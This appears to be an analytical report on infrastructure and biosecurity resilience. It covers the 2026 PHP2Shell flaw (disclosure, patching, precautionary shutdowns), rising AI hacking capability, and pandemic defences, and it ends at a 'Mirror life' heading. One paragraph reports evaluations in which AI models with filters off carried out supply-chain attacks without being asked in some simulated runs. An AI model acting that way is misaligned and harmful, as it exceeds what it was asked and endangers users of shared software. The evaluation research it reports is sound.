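AI made the neglected problem urgent in the summer of 2026. Calif, a security company, began an audit on 30 July with money from OpenAI and help from its model GPT-5.6 Sol. On 11 August it reported a working attack with the same root cause. OpenAI independently pointed to that cause the same day, and Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reported another route on 24 August. A consultant in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* stresses that a human at Calif decided where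 to look. But Wiz says in The Jakarta Post's *Government websites go dark after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026) that the manual work would have been hard to do before AI, and even harder to scale.

PHP's developers now treated the fix as their top priority and planned to release it on 22 October. On 20 October, details began to spread on social media, including a severity score of 10 (the real one was 9.2). Calif accidentally published a video of the attack. Chainguard, a company with early access to the fix, released corrected software before everyone else could. The developers brought the release forward to 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report.

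By then, many organisations had taken their websites offline rather than wait. The Korea Times' *Govts, companies take websites offline over PHP vulnerabilities* (2026) lists shutdowns at the Port of Rotterdam, French local government offices, Finland's public web services, Japan's tax agency and many Dutch hospitals. The Dutch cybersecurity agency also took down its website.

Most sites came back quickly. DigiD, the login that Dutch residents use for taxes and medical portals, returned the same evening, according to Nieuws.nl's *Website DigiD weer toegankelijk* (2026). The Dutch data protection authority's site was still down when Hart van Nederland's *Veel websites weer online na beveiligingslek, maar nog niet allemaal* reported that many others had returned. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* puts the outages at "hours or days". Installing the fix took much longer. Cybernews'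 *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) cites figures from the internet-scanning company Censys showing that more than half of some 50 million exposed servers still lacked it on 19 November.

### Precaution or damage

Operators caused nearly all the disruption in the first days by switching off their own sites. Germany's digital ministry knew of no security incidents. The Korea Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* reports that Belgium's foreign ministry went offline although the country's cybersecurity centre had recorded no attacks on Belgian websites.

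Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* describes the most serious case on record. An attacker combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw to take over Palo Alto Networks firewalls, which run PHP on their management pages. Inside one network with links to the US government, the attacker decrypted a stored password and then tried passwords on every user account.

Some early reports of attacks were wrong or premature. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, linked PHP2Shell to attacks on European government bodies but withdrew the claim on 25 October, according to Mynavi News' *PHP2Shellの緊急修正だけでは不十分、稼働環境の検証と侵害調査が必要* (2026). The hosting company Webglobe saw thousands of suspicious requests, but its chief technology officer says in Lupa.cz's *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe* that most were scans by tools people had built to check whether their servers were vulnerable.

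Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, concluded on 30 October that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. About three weeks after the fix, experts in an ITPro article knew of millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. One reason is that an attacker needs to know how the target's copy of PHP lays out its memory, which is hard to work out remotely without crashing PHP. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking in December whether the episode had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria".

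If the early shutdowns alone had prevented disaster, attackers should have easily compromised the tens of millions of servers that still lacked the fix a month later. There is no sign that they did, so the immediate danger was probably smaller than it looked on 21 October. This comparison is rough, because filters from companies such as Cloudflare protected some of those servers, and one form of the attack reads passwords from memory without leaving malicious files behind.

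A shutdown can be a good decision even if no attack comes. Suppose a shutdown would take a service offline for 8 hours, and a break-in would take it offline for 20 days, or 480 hours. The shutdown is worth it if it lowers the chance of a break-in by more than 8/480, or about 1.7 percentage points. On 21 October a careful official could easily have believed it would. The calculation is different for a service that people need every hour, because people may die during 8 hours without it, and for a site that could have stayed online behind a good filter.

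### Maintainers who cannot keep up

Very few people maintain PHP, given how much of the web depends on it. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee, its executive director, and 14 mostly part-time contractors. Since July 2026 the security team has published 15 vulnerabilities and dealt with over 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI makes it very easy to write a plausible but useless report, but somebody who understands PHP still has to read it.

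In May, before the emergency, the PHP Foundation (2026) announced that a grant from Alpha-Omega, an open-source security programme, would help it set up a security team. The Foundation says that several people could not have worked full time on the fix without its funding.

However, more money would not have settled the argument over which fix to choose. Root.cz's *PHP chce vylepšit bezpečnostní politiku a nasadí více odborníků, auditorů i nástrojů* reports that the security team plans to allow majority decisions and to involve the Foundation's leaders earlier when a problem is hard, changes that cost almost nothing. A wider audit in 2024 might have found more flaws, but the same small team would have had to handle them under the same decision rule.

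### Keeping a secret until the fix is ready

Software developers normally keep a flaw private until users can protect themselves. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), published two months before the emergency, warns that even the title of a public code change can reveal a flaw. The Foundation kept the flaw in this case private for more than two months.

But suppliers need the fix early if their customers are to get it on the first day, and every extra recipient could leak it. Suppose each has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking it by mistake. With 30 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent. With 100 it is 63 per cent. Chainguard was unlucky, but a leak by one of the recipients was not very surprising. A sensible plan would assume a leak and have the fix ready to publish within an hour of one.

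Secrecy may also have failed earlier. Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws against one of its decoy servers on 17 October, four days before the release. The attacker may have learned about the flaws from somebody or found them independently, as several teams of defenders had. Secrecy gives less protection when many people have tools that can find the same flaw.

### Getting the fix onto the servers

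Webglobe, which runs 1,200 servers, patched the supported versions of PHP in about three hours. That evening it installed fixes that a Debian developer had prepared for many older versions. It had to write its own fixes for the oldest versions, which took all of the next day. This is the company's own account, but it includes enough awkward detail to be believable, such as overloaded download sites and an extension the team had to leave out.

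Most operators are less well prepared. Tom's Hardware reported that about 73 per cent of PHP installations used versions that the developers no longer supported. Censys data in The Jakarta Post give a lower figure, about 1.5 million of the 2.6 million hosts that reported a version. Small site owners may also have wrongly believed they were safe. The security company Wordfence warned in *European governments shut down online services as hackers exploit critical PHP vulnerabilities* (2026) that automatic updates to WordPress, the most popular website software, would not fix the PHP underneath it.

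Some organisations didn't know where they had PHP. In The Free Press Journal's *PHP Security Vulnerabilities Explained*, a Sophos expert says the immediate challenge is finding every copy, because PHP sits inside many products that don't mention it. Organisations can easily overlook a copy in a firewall.

Tolmo, a security start-up, built a working attack in under 24 hours, though only against its own test system. If a criminal had also needed one day, Webglobe's supported servers would have been patched 21 hours before the attack was ready. A server that still lacked the fix on 19 November would have been exposed for at least 28 days. The average delay does not show this difference, so a patching target should limit how many servers may still lack the fix after a given time.

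Even the number of unpatched servers is uncertain. Censys first estimated about 45.7 million, and the figure later fell to about 29 million. Some suppliers fix old versions without changing the version number, so a safe server can look vulnerable. Another 62 per cent of servers don't report their version, partly because many operators turned off version reporting to hinder attackers.

A patch also doesn't stop an attacker from using a password they have already stolen. An organisation that was exposed before it patched should search its records back to at least 17 October and replace the passwords and keys that the server held. It should end every open login session too, because changing a password often doesn't log out somebody who has stolen a session cookie, the small file that keeps a user signed in.

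### One component, many services

PHP is a clear example of a common-cause failure. Organisations as different as a port, a tax office and a football association had the same weakness on the same afternoon. The fixes also depended on shared sources. Webglobe found the download sites overloaded because so many others needed them, and Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) noted that one volunteer-run source of PHP packages would have no update that day.

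Operators then spread the disruption further by going offline as a precaution. Each may have been right to do so, but when thousands go offline together, people lose the alternatives they would normally turn to. Australia's cybersecurity website, which carried the official advice on the flaws, also went down.

Some of these outages caused inconvenience because there was no fallback. At about seven in the evening, a Dutch charity that grants last wishes to dying people still couldn't open its digital schedule, according to Dagblad010's *Diverse websites weer online na beveiligingslek in PHP* (2026). Drivers couldn't see the national road agency's full traffic information. Geo News' *Critical PHP flaw ‘PHP2Shell' triggers global website shutdowns as fix goes live* (2026) reports that Denmark's school communication platform was also offline. The charity could have managed mostly with a printed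 copy of the next day's schedule, though it would have to keep the copy safe and up to date.

DigiD is a harder case, since many services rely on it and few people have another way to log in. Biometric Update's *DDoS attack on DigiD exposes fragility of Dutch government login backbone* (2026) reports that attackers disrupted it by flooding it with traffic on 30 October, nine days after the PHP shutdown and a day before businesses' VAT returns were due. DigiD was available 99.57 per cent of the time in the year to August, above the 99.5 per cent the government requires.

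DigiD could meet its availability target and still leave a gap, because the target allows 0.5 per cent downtime, about 44 hours a year, all of which could fall in tax week. The target also excludes planned maintenance. A Dutch technologist says that six-hour maintenance shutdowns caused immediate problems at emergency departments. A better target would limit the longest single outage and require a way to identify patients without DigiD.

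### How fast AI hacking ability is growing

PHP's developers had more than two months between Calif's report and the public fix. Future teams may get less, because AI models are improving quickly at the same work. AISI measures this progress by how long the tasks that models can complete would take a human expert. In late 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months for hacking tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reported that newer models were ahead of that trend. It also gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's more general software tasks, based on the task length at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time.

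If a model can handle a one-hour task today, in a year it will handle tasks of nearly three hours if the length doubles every eight months, or more than seven hours if it doubles every 4.2 months. A hospital that takes a year to replace a system should plan for the faster rate, because it would lose much more by preparing too little than by preparing too early.

AISI also studies what models do without instructions. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber filters off, carried out a supply-chain attack without being asked in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model Calif had used on PHP, was 6.3 per cent. Supply-chain attacks reach their victims through software they trust, which makes these attacks especially dangerous to shared components.

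These numbers don't directly predict real break-ins. Human hours are a crude measure of how hard a task is for a machine, and a trend based on a few models can change with the next release. The tests also use simulated systems, and PHP2Shell showed how hard it can be to repeat a laboratory attack on real ones.

### When finding flaws faster helps

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws faster, which makes software safer if developers fix the flaws and users install the fixes. Suppose AI tools find 100 real flaws a month in a project whose developers can fix 40. After six months, the developers have fixed 240 and have a backlog of 360. If the tools find 200 a month instead, the developers still fix 240, but the backlog is 960. The project then has a longer list of unfixed flaws to protect from theft.

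Fake reports make this worse by taking up time developers need for repairs. If developers spend half their hours sorting reports, they fix only 20 flaws a month and the backlog grows faster.

A published fix can also harm people who don't install it, because AI tools can turn it into an attack, as they did with Firefox. Each release makes operators who update within hours safer but leaves those who take months exposed to more published weaknesses. PHP's next regular release, on 19 November, fixed 18 numbered vulnerabilities and more than 100 other bugs, according to Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws*. More than half of the exposed servers had not yet dealt with the October vulnerabilities.

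The long-run outlook may be better, because old software contains a finite number of serious flaws, and a team that removes them faster than new code adds them will eventually have less to fix. Until then, flaws may be found faster than people can repair them. The Straits Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI uncovers flaws in code* (2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities discovered in 2026 was on track to roughly double the record set in 2025. The number of people able to repair them is unlikely to have doubled as well.

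### Infrastructure that depends on AI

AI is also becoming a component of essential services, and it could fail in all of them at once, as PHP did. RAND Europe worked with AISI on a framework for finding gaps in such infrastructure. The framework covers a service's exposure to AI, the sources of fragility, and the maturity of the safeguards.

An electricity company that uses an AI model to forecast demand shows why exposure, fragility and the maturity of safeguards all matter. Its exposure is low if engineers check the forecast against their own, and high if the model's output directly controls power stations. The arrangement is fragile if the model comes from a single supplier, if nobody can tell when a forecast is wrong, or if the supplier can change the model overnight. The safeguards are mature if staff have recently run the grid for a day without the model, and immature if the only safeguard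 is a paragraph in a manual.

High exposure therefore doesn't prove there is a gap, since good safeguards can make up for it. A regulator would also need to combine the answers from different companies. Ten grid operators might each have a sound plan for switching to another AI supplier, but if all the suppliers rent computers from the same cloud company, a failure there could defeat every plan. PHP's hidden copies suggest that many operators won't know what they depend on until somebody makes them check.

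The framework doesn't define how much fragility is too much, so each service still needs a target, such as the longest time it can run safely without its AI system.

### Long losses of power, communications and food

Websites can usually be restored within days. Losing electricity is more serious because almost every other service needs it and some grid equipment is slow to replace. Most large blackouts are short. For example, Spain and Portugal lost power around midday on 28 April 2025 and had most of it back by the next morning. Engineers could restart the grid in stages because the equipment had not been destroyed.

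After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in September 2017, some homes had no electricity for nearly 11 months. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in about the first five months. The hurricane caused many of these deaths in other ways, so the figure doesn't measure deaths from the blackout alone. But Puerto Rico also had outside help from the mainland, and a whole continent without power would not have such help.

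A cyberattack would have to do physical damage to cause a similar outage, for example by wrecking large transformers, which can take a year or more to replace. This is much harder than breaking into a website, and no attack has done it on a national scale. Defenders should still plan for it, because the usual backups are designed for short outages. Mobile phone masts often have batteries for only a few hours. Hospitals have generators, but their fuel comes from depots whose pumps need electricity. Fuel drivers get their orders by phone, and the engineers restarting the grid also need to talk to each other.

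Backup plans should therefore break these circular dependencies where it is cheapest to do so. A depot could have a hand pump or its own generator. Grid operators could use radios with several days of power. Households with stored water and a battery radio would leave more emergency supplies for others.

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research organisation, studies what would happen if electricity and industry failed across much of the world. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf et al., 2024) estimates the effect on crop yields, using a statistical model of how they depend on inputs such as fertiliser, pesticides and machinery. Depending on the crop, yields of maize, rice, soybean and wheat would fall by 15 to 37 per cent in the first year, with existing stocks of these inputs rationed, and by 35 to 48 per cent once the stocks had gone. Most African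 countries would lose less, because their farms use fewer of these inputs.

These are estimates for a catastrophe that has never happened, and the model covers growing food but not distributing it. A city with a full granary 200 kilometres away could still go hungry without fuel to transport the grain. People would adapt, though, and could eat grain that now feeds animals, plant more land and waste less. ALLFED's researchers have proposed cheap preparations such as shortwave radio, which can reach across continents without cables or masts, and instructions for making simple tools and running vehicles on gas from wood. Nobody has tested whether a country could distribute and use these at the scale required.

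Preparing for this is probably worthwhile if it is cheap. A radio network and a tested plan for rationing fuel would also be useful in a hurricane or an ordinary war. A second national electricity grid would help too, but hardly any country could justify the cost for such an unlikely event.

### Comparing the remedies

The main proposals work on different parts of the problem and take very different amounts of time. The times below are rough judgements.

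| Remedy | Main gap it narrows | Likely time to put in place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-assisted patching | Too few people to repair flaws | Months |
| Early access for defenders | Too little warning | Weeks |
| Memory-safe rewriting | Repeated flaws of the same kind | Years |
| Formal verification | Flaws in a few critical components | Years |
| Network separation | Damage that spreads after a break-in | Months to years |
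| Manual operation | No service when computers fail | Months, then regular practice |

*AI-assisted patching* is the most direct answer to the backlog. UK pilots have fixed over a thousand potential vulnerabilities, which is encouraging, though some of those flaws may never have been usable in an attack. The results would be more informative if they included the share of flaws that were serious, the hours staff spent checking each repair, and the number of repairs that broke something. For PHP's stalled fix, checking the change was probably harder than writing the few lines of code. AI could help more by testing each proposed fix against thousands of existing programs, which might have ended the PHP argument in 2024.

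*Early access* gave PHP its 71 days. OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme let Calif and the PHP Foundation use its AI tools, so defenders made the discovery, and Linux suppliers had packages ready because they received the fix early. Anthropic similarly gave a limited group of companies and agencies access to its Mythos model in April 2026. The approach works best for organisations that are already well connected. A small hosting company usually gets no warning, and early access doesn't help organisations that lack the staff to use it. Even so, this remedy has the best evidence from the emergency itself, since a criminal who had found the flaws first would have given defenders no time.

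*Memory-safe languages* prevent programs from using memory in the ways that made PHP2Shell possible. PHP consists of hundreds of thousands of lines of C, which has no such protection. Google reports that memory flaws fell from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024, as its developers wrote more new code in safe languages. They didn't rewrite everything, because old code tends to get safer as people find its flaws, but the faulty code behind PHP2Shell had existed since at least 2012. For PHP, it would make sense to start by rewriting the parts that handle requests from strangers.

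*Formal verification* goes further by proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system core. Its original proof covered about 8,700 lines of C and took around 20 person-years. At the same rate, 200,000 lines would take about 460 person-years. AI may greatly reduce this effort, and later projects can reuse some of the work, but a proof doesn't show that the specification itself is right. Formal verification suits components that are small, critical and rarely change, such as the controller that keeps a pump within safe limits.

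*Network separation* is based on the assumption that attackers will get in somewhere. The confirmed PHP2Shell break-ins centred on firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet, so moving those pages to a private network would have stopped most of them. Separation also has to be good enough for operators to trust it. In May 2021, criminals attacked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel along the US east coast. The company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, and it stayed shut for five days. As with PHP, much of the harm occurred because operators couldn't be sure that the rest of the system was safe.

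Manual operation is the defence with the strongest evidence for physical infrastructure. In December 2015, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by opening circuit breakers at three electricity companies. Staff drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within several hours. Manual operation works whatever software the attackers use, so better AI models don't make it obsolete. But it needs equipment that can still be operated by hand and staff who know how to do it, and companies tend to lose both when they automate. A town where only two engineers can run the pumps by hand can also lose this defence when one of them retires.

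Most organisations should start by listing the software they run, turning on automatic updates and keeping management pages off the public internet. These steps are cheap and would have helped against PHP2Shell. Essential services also need a practised way to work without their computers. Rewriting and verifying the components that everyone shares deserves steady funding, but this work will arrive too late for the next few emergencies.

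## Gaps in defences against biological threats

A vaccine is the closest equivalent to a software fix for a new disease, but it takes longer. PHP's developers published a fix 71 days after they learned of a working attack. Chinese scientists shared the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020, and Britain approved the first vaccine to pass a large trial 327 days later, on 2 December. Until a vaccine arrives, a society has to rely on noticing the outbreak early, protecting people from infection and keeping essential work going.

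An outbreak can be natural, accidental or deliberate. The cause matters for prevention and for any criminal case, but hospitals and waterworks have to respond before the cause is known. Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19 more than six years after it appeared. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, puts the pandemic's toll at 7 million or more reported deaths and about $13.8 trillion in lost output.

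The table sets out five steps of defence. Most of the figures are American, and the targets mix official goals with rough judgements.

| Step | Capacity | Reasonable target | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control of materials | No general US law makes DNA suppliers screen orders | All suppliers screen all orders and customers | Unknown, perhaps up to a fifth of world capacity |
| Early detection | Wastewater monitoring covers 42 to 47 per cent of Americans | 80 per cent | 33 to 38 percentage points |
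| Protection from infection | About 12 million respirators in the US stockpile in March 2020 | 3.5 billion for a year-long severe pandemic | Over 99 per cent |
| Medical countermeasures | 327 days from genome to vaccine | 100 days | 227 days |
| Continuity of essential work | No national measure | Enough trained staff with 35 per cent absent | Different for each workplace |

### Control of dangerous materials

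Laboratories order synthetic DNA by post to develop vaccines, drugs and crops. A supplier that screens its orders compares each one with the sequences of known dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer is a real researcher with a good reason to want the DNA. A specialist then reviews anything suspicious.

The customer check matters because almost all orders are legitimate. Suppose suppliers receive a million orders a year, of which 10 are malicious, and their software flags 9 of those 10 and 1 per cent of the rest. Reviewers get about 10,000 flagged orders, only 9 of them malicious. If identity checks quickly clear 95 per cent of the honest customers in this group, about 500 orders are left to investigate. Careful review still costs money, so suppliers that do it are at a disadvantage against those that skip it.

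US law covers gene synthesis orders unevenly. Researchers with federal funding must use suppliers that screen, but much of the remaining market relies on voluntary standards. The Federal Select Agent Program controls listed organisms and toxins. Legis1 (2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service found no single federal law beyond that program that enforces biosafety and biosecurity. In May 2025 the president ordered the White House science office to revise the screening rules within 90 days. In July 2026 the research service couldn't determine whether the office had done so. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* notes that the president's order also called for a strategy to cover work without federal funding.

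The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill, would have the Commerce Department write binding rules requiring suppliers to screen both orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) supports the bill and says many leading US firms already apply its standards. Compliance is therefore probably affordable. But the firms that don't apply the standards matter most, because a customer refused by careful suppliers can buy from them instead.

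Other countries have the same problem. The UK's 2024 screening guidance is voluntary, and the European Commission proposed binding rules only in December 2025. An industry consortium with its own screening protocol has long claimed that its members have about 80 per cent of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. Some suppliers outside the consortium may also screen orders, so the unscreened share could be less than a fifth.

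Most screening checks sequences against a list, which can't include a pathogen that nobody has described. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want suppliers to use software that predicts what a sequence does. This is a good long-term aim, but such predictions are hard and could produce many false alarms. It makes sense to require list-based screening everywhere first and add prediction as it improves.

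Screening doesn't prevent accidents in laboratories that obtained their materials legally. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a licensed research site at Pirbright in England, probably through faulty drains, and infected cattle nearby. *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* (2026), a white paper based on surveys, interviews and workshops, finds that the United States has one of the most sophisticated policy frameworks in the world, but that safety in practice depends heavily on each institution's money and expertise. The share of high-risk laboratories that had recently passed an unannounced inspection would be a better indicator than the number of written safety plans, which would miss this gap.

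### Early detection

Infected people often shed a virus's genetic material into the sewers, even if they have no symptoms or can't see a doctor. One sample from a treatment plant can therefore cover a whole city. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the virus showed up in wastewater four to seven days before a surge in cases. If infections double every three days, that much warning lets officials act when the outbreak is 2.5 to 5 times smaller than it would be when cases surge.

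This evidence comes from a virus that laboratories already knew how to test for. The US government spent about $500 million on its wastewater network between 2021 and 2024, but the network mostly uses tests for particular pathogens, which would probably miss a new one. *Metagenomic sequencing* reads all the genetic material in a sample, so analysts can look for sequences that are unfamiliar or quickly becoming more common. It costs much more, and a new virus may be only a tiny trace among the remains of gut bacteria and food. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want metagenomic sequencing at every US site within five years.

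They give the network's coverage as both 47 and 42 per cent of the population, possibly because the figures have different dates. Their 80 per cent target is for next-day sequencing of priority pathogen samples, but it is also sensible for wastewater coverage. A much higher target would be unrealistic because about a fifth of American homes have septic tanks and no sewer connection. The last part of the gap would also be the most expensive to close, because small rural plants each serve few people.

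Testing travellers can give earlier warning of a disease from abroad. Since 2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has taken nasal swabs from volunteers arriving at some airports, and also tests wastewater from aircraft. The programme found one sub-variant of the omicron strain 43 days before anyone else reported it in the United States. But it samples only some flights and is little help with an outbreak that starts at home.

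Officials also need a working test once they know what to look for. The United States and South Korea detected their first COVID-19 cases on the same day. South Korea already had emergency rules that let many laboratories start testing quickly. The United States authorised only the CDC's test, and contamination during manufacture made some of the results invalid. University hospitals could run accurate tests but weren't allowed to use them on patients until regulators relaxed the rules in late February. This gap was mostly regulatory, so closing it would cost very little.

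Funding for detection tends to come during a crisis and end afterwards. The wastewater network has never had a permanent budget. In 2025 the US health department withdrew $11.4 billion from state and local public health, including $8.9 billion in grants for controlling infectious disease. States challenged the cuts in court, but many have not got the money back, so the shortfall may well be growing.

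Sewage monitoring also depends on public trust. Sewage from a whole city reveals little about any one person, but a sample from a single prison or campus could stigmatise the people there. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want laboratories to remove human DNA from the data, and want police and insurers banned from using the data unless a law explicitly allows it. Without such rules, towns might refuse to take part.

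### Protection from infection

A vaccine or laboratory test usually has to be designed for one disease, whereas a respirator filter catches particles whatever they carry. Biosecurity researchers call measures like the filter *pathogen-agnostic*. They are most attractive when nobody knows what the next threat will be, because a country can buy them in advance.

For example, a country might face ten equally likely and equally harmful pathogens, eight of them airborne. A perfect vaccine against one would prevent 10 per cent of the expected harm. Respirators and cleaner air that prevented 40 per cent of the harm from any airborne pathogen would prevent 32 per cent (0.8 × 0.4). If one pathogen accounted for half the expected harm, a perfect vaccine against it would prevent more harm than the respirators and cleaner air. Respirators and air cleaning do little against diseases that spread through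 food, water or insect bites.

An N95 respirator filters out at least 95 per cent of the particles that are hardest to catch, if it seals against the face. In March 2020, US officials estimated that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion of them in a year. The national stockpile held about 12 million, or 0.3 per cent of that number. The government bought many more during the pandemic, so these figures don't measure the gap today.

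Reusable respirators, which have a rubber facepiece and replaceable filters, may be a cheaper way to close the gap. The city of 200,000 people in the earlier example might have 20,000 essential workers. If each used one disposable respirator per shift, five days a week for 26 weeks, the city would need 2.6 million respirators, which would cost $2.6 million at $1 each. Buying each worker one reusable respirator at $30 would cost $600,000, plus filters, and the stockpile would take up far less warehouse space. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also recommend reusable equipment, along with more varied suppliers and production at home or in allied countries.

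Masks have shown smaller benefits in trials than in filter tests. Jason Abaluck and colleagues promoted masks in hundreds of villages in Bangladesh during the pandemic. Promoting surgical masks cut confirmed symptomatic COVID-19 by about 11 per cent, although only 42 per cent of people in the campaign villages wore a mask properly, compared with 13 per cent in the others. A trial among health workers was inconclusive about whether N95s protected them better than surgical masks, partly because staff could also catch the virus outside work. Mask stockpiles should therefore come with fit testing and practice in wearing them.

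Cleaner air protects people who aren't wearing protective equipment. Ventilation replaces the air in a room, filters remove particles from it, and ultraviolet light inactivates microbes in it. Engineers compare all three by the number of *air changes per hour* that would have the same effect.

The CDC has recommended at least five air changes an hour since 2023, so a classroom with two is three short. In the standard model, the chance of infection is 1 − e^(−d), where d is the dose a person breathes in and is inversely proportional to the supply of clean air. If 20 per cent of the pupils would catch a disease at two air changes an hour, d is 0.223. At six air changes an hour, d falls to 0.074 and the chance of infection to about 7 per cent.

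*Far-ultraviolet* lamps could go much further. Conventional germicidal light can harm eyes and skin, so installers keep it away from people. Far-ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, barely penetrates the outer layer of dead skin or the film of tears over the eye, so the lamps may be safe to use in occupied rooms. Ewan Eadie and colleagues tested some in a room-sized chamber with three air changes an hour, and airborne bacteria fell by 98.4 per cent. Ventilation alone would need another 184 air changes an hour to match that, since 3 / (3 + 184) is 1.6 per cent, the share of bacteria that remained.

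Chamber tests of far-ultraviolet lamps can't show how many infections the lamps would prevent among people who also meet in corridors, on buses and at home. Ultraviolet lamps seemed to reduce measles in some American schools in the 1940s, but later trials were disappointing, probably because the children also mixed elsewhere. Far-ultraviolet lamps also produce a little ozone, which can irritate the lungs and react with other chemicals indoors. Hospitals and care homes should probably run proper trials of the lamps before governments buy them in bulk. Better filters and ventilation are already worth installing.

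### Vaccines and treatments

In 2020, Moderna gave the first trial dose of its mRNA COVID-19 vaccine 66 days after the virus's genome was published. An mRNA vaccine carries instructions that tell the body's cells to make a harmless piece of the virus, which trains the immune system. To target a new virus, the manufacturer changes the instructions and keeps most of the production process. Large trials and expanding manufacturing took most of the next 261 days.

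The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund for vaccine development, wants to cut the time needed to produce a new vaccine to about 100 days. Before an emergency, scientists would develop prototype vaccines for families of viruses, and governments would agree contracts and trial plans. Factories would stay ready between emergencies. This could work well for a virus whose relatives researchers have already studied. It is much less certain to work for an unfamiliar pathogen, and there is still no HIV vaccine after more than 40 years of research.

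Being unprepared to run large clinical trials in an emergency is a separate gap. In 2020 the UK tested several treatments in one large, simple trial across its hospitals, and within about three months found that a cheap steroid saved lives. The United States started hundreds of small trials, many of which recruited too few patients to show whether a treatment worked. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose that major hospitals keep permanent trial teams with contracts already in place. This is one of their most convincing ideas, because the hospitals would also use the teams between emergencies.

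Even 100 days is a long time in an outbreak. If 100 infections double every week, there will be about 2 million after 100 days. If respirators, cleaner air and distancing slow the doubling time to two weeks, there will be about 14,000. How useful a fast vaccine can be therefore depends heavily on these other defences.

### Keeping essential work going

Electricity, water and food have to reach people throughout an outbreak, even if about a third of the workers are absent, as in Exercise Cygnus.

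A control room that needs 8 trained operators and employs 10 would have enough people on only 26 per cent of days if each operator had a 35 per cent chance of being absent, independently of the others. Training four more people would raise this to 82 per cent. Halving absence among the original 10 instead, perhaps with respirators and cleaner air, would raise it to 75 per cent.

The real figures could be worse, because colleagues infect each other and a whole shift may fall ill together. In spring 2020, New York's grid operator had some of its staff live on site for weeks to avoid this. Separate teams that never meet would be easier on the staff, but this requires enough people for two teams. Each essential service should know how many people can do its critical jobs and how many of them could be missing at once. Protective equipment also matters because many healthy workers would probably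 refuse to come in without it if a disease were much deadlier than COVID-19.

### How far AI raises the hazard

AI could help unskilled people do dangerous laboratory work, or make skilled people more capable. The best public evidence on unskilled people comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human help on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus used isn't known to cause disease.

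One group of 76 people could use the internet but not AI. The other group of 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. On the main measure, four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. This difference could easily be chance.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. With AI, 68.8 per cent of participants succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55.3 per cent without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

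So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't quickly turn novices into competent virologists, but it isn't evidence that AI made no difference.

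The result is also hard to apply to a real attacker. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and simplified tasks, so a real project would have been harder. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial. It had no authority over the design, but an independent repeat would still be welcome.

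The trial's greatest limitation is probably the age of its models. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks, and every model tested is now well behind the frontier. If the length of software task that AI can complete has doubled roughly every four months, as METR estimates, it would have grown about tenfold in the 14 months since the trial. AI may improve more slowly at teaching someone to judge by eye whether cells are healthy, but a 2025 result is still weak evidence of what novices could do with a 2026 model.

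Trained people may now be a larger concern than novices, because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) concludes that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, although Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and no public trial has measured the effect on experts, as Hong and colleagues' trial did for novices. Planners should probably assume that the hazard is rising by an unknown amount, which strengthens the case for defences that work against any pathogen.

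### Mirror life

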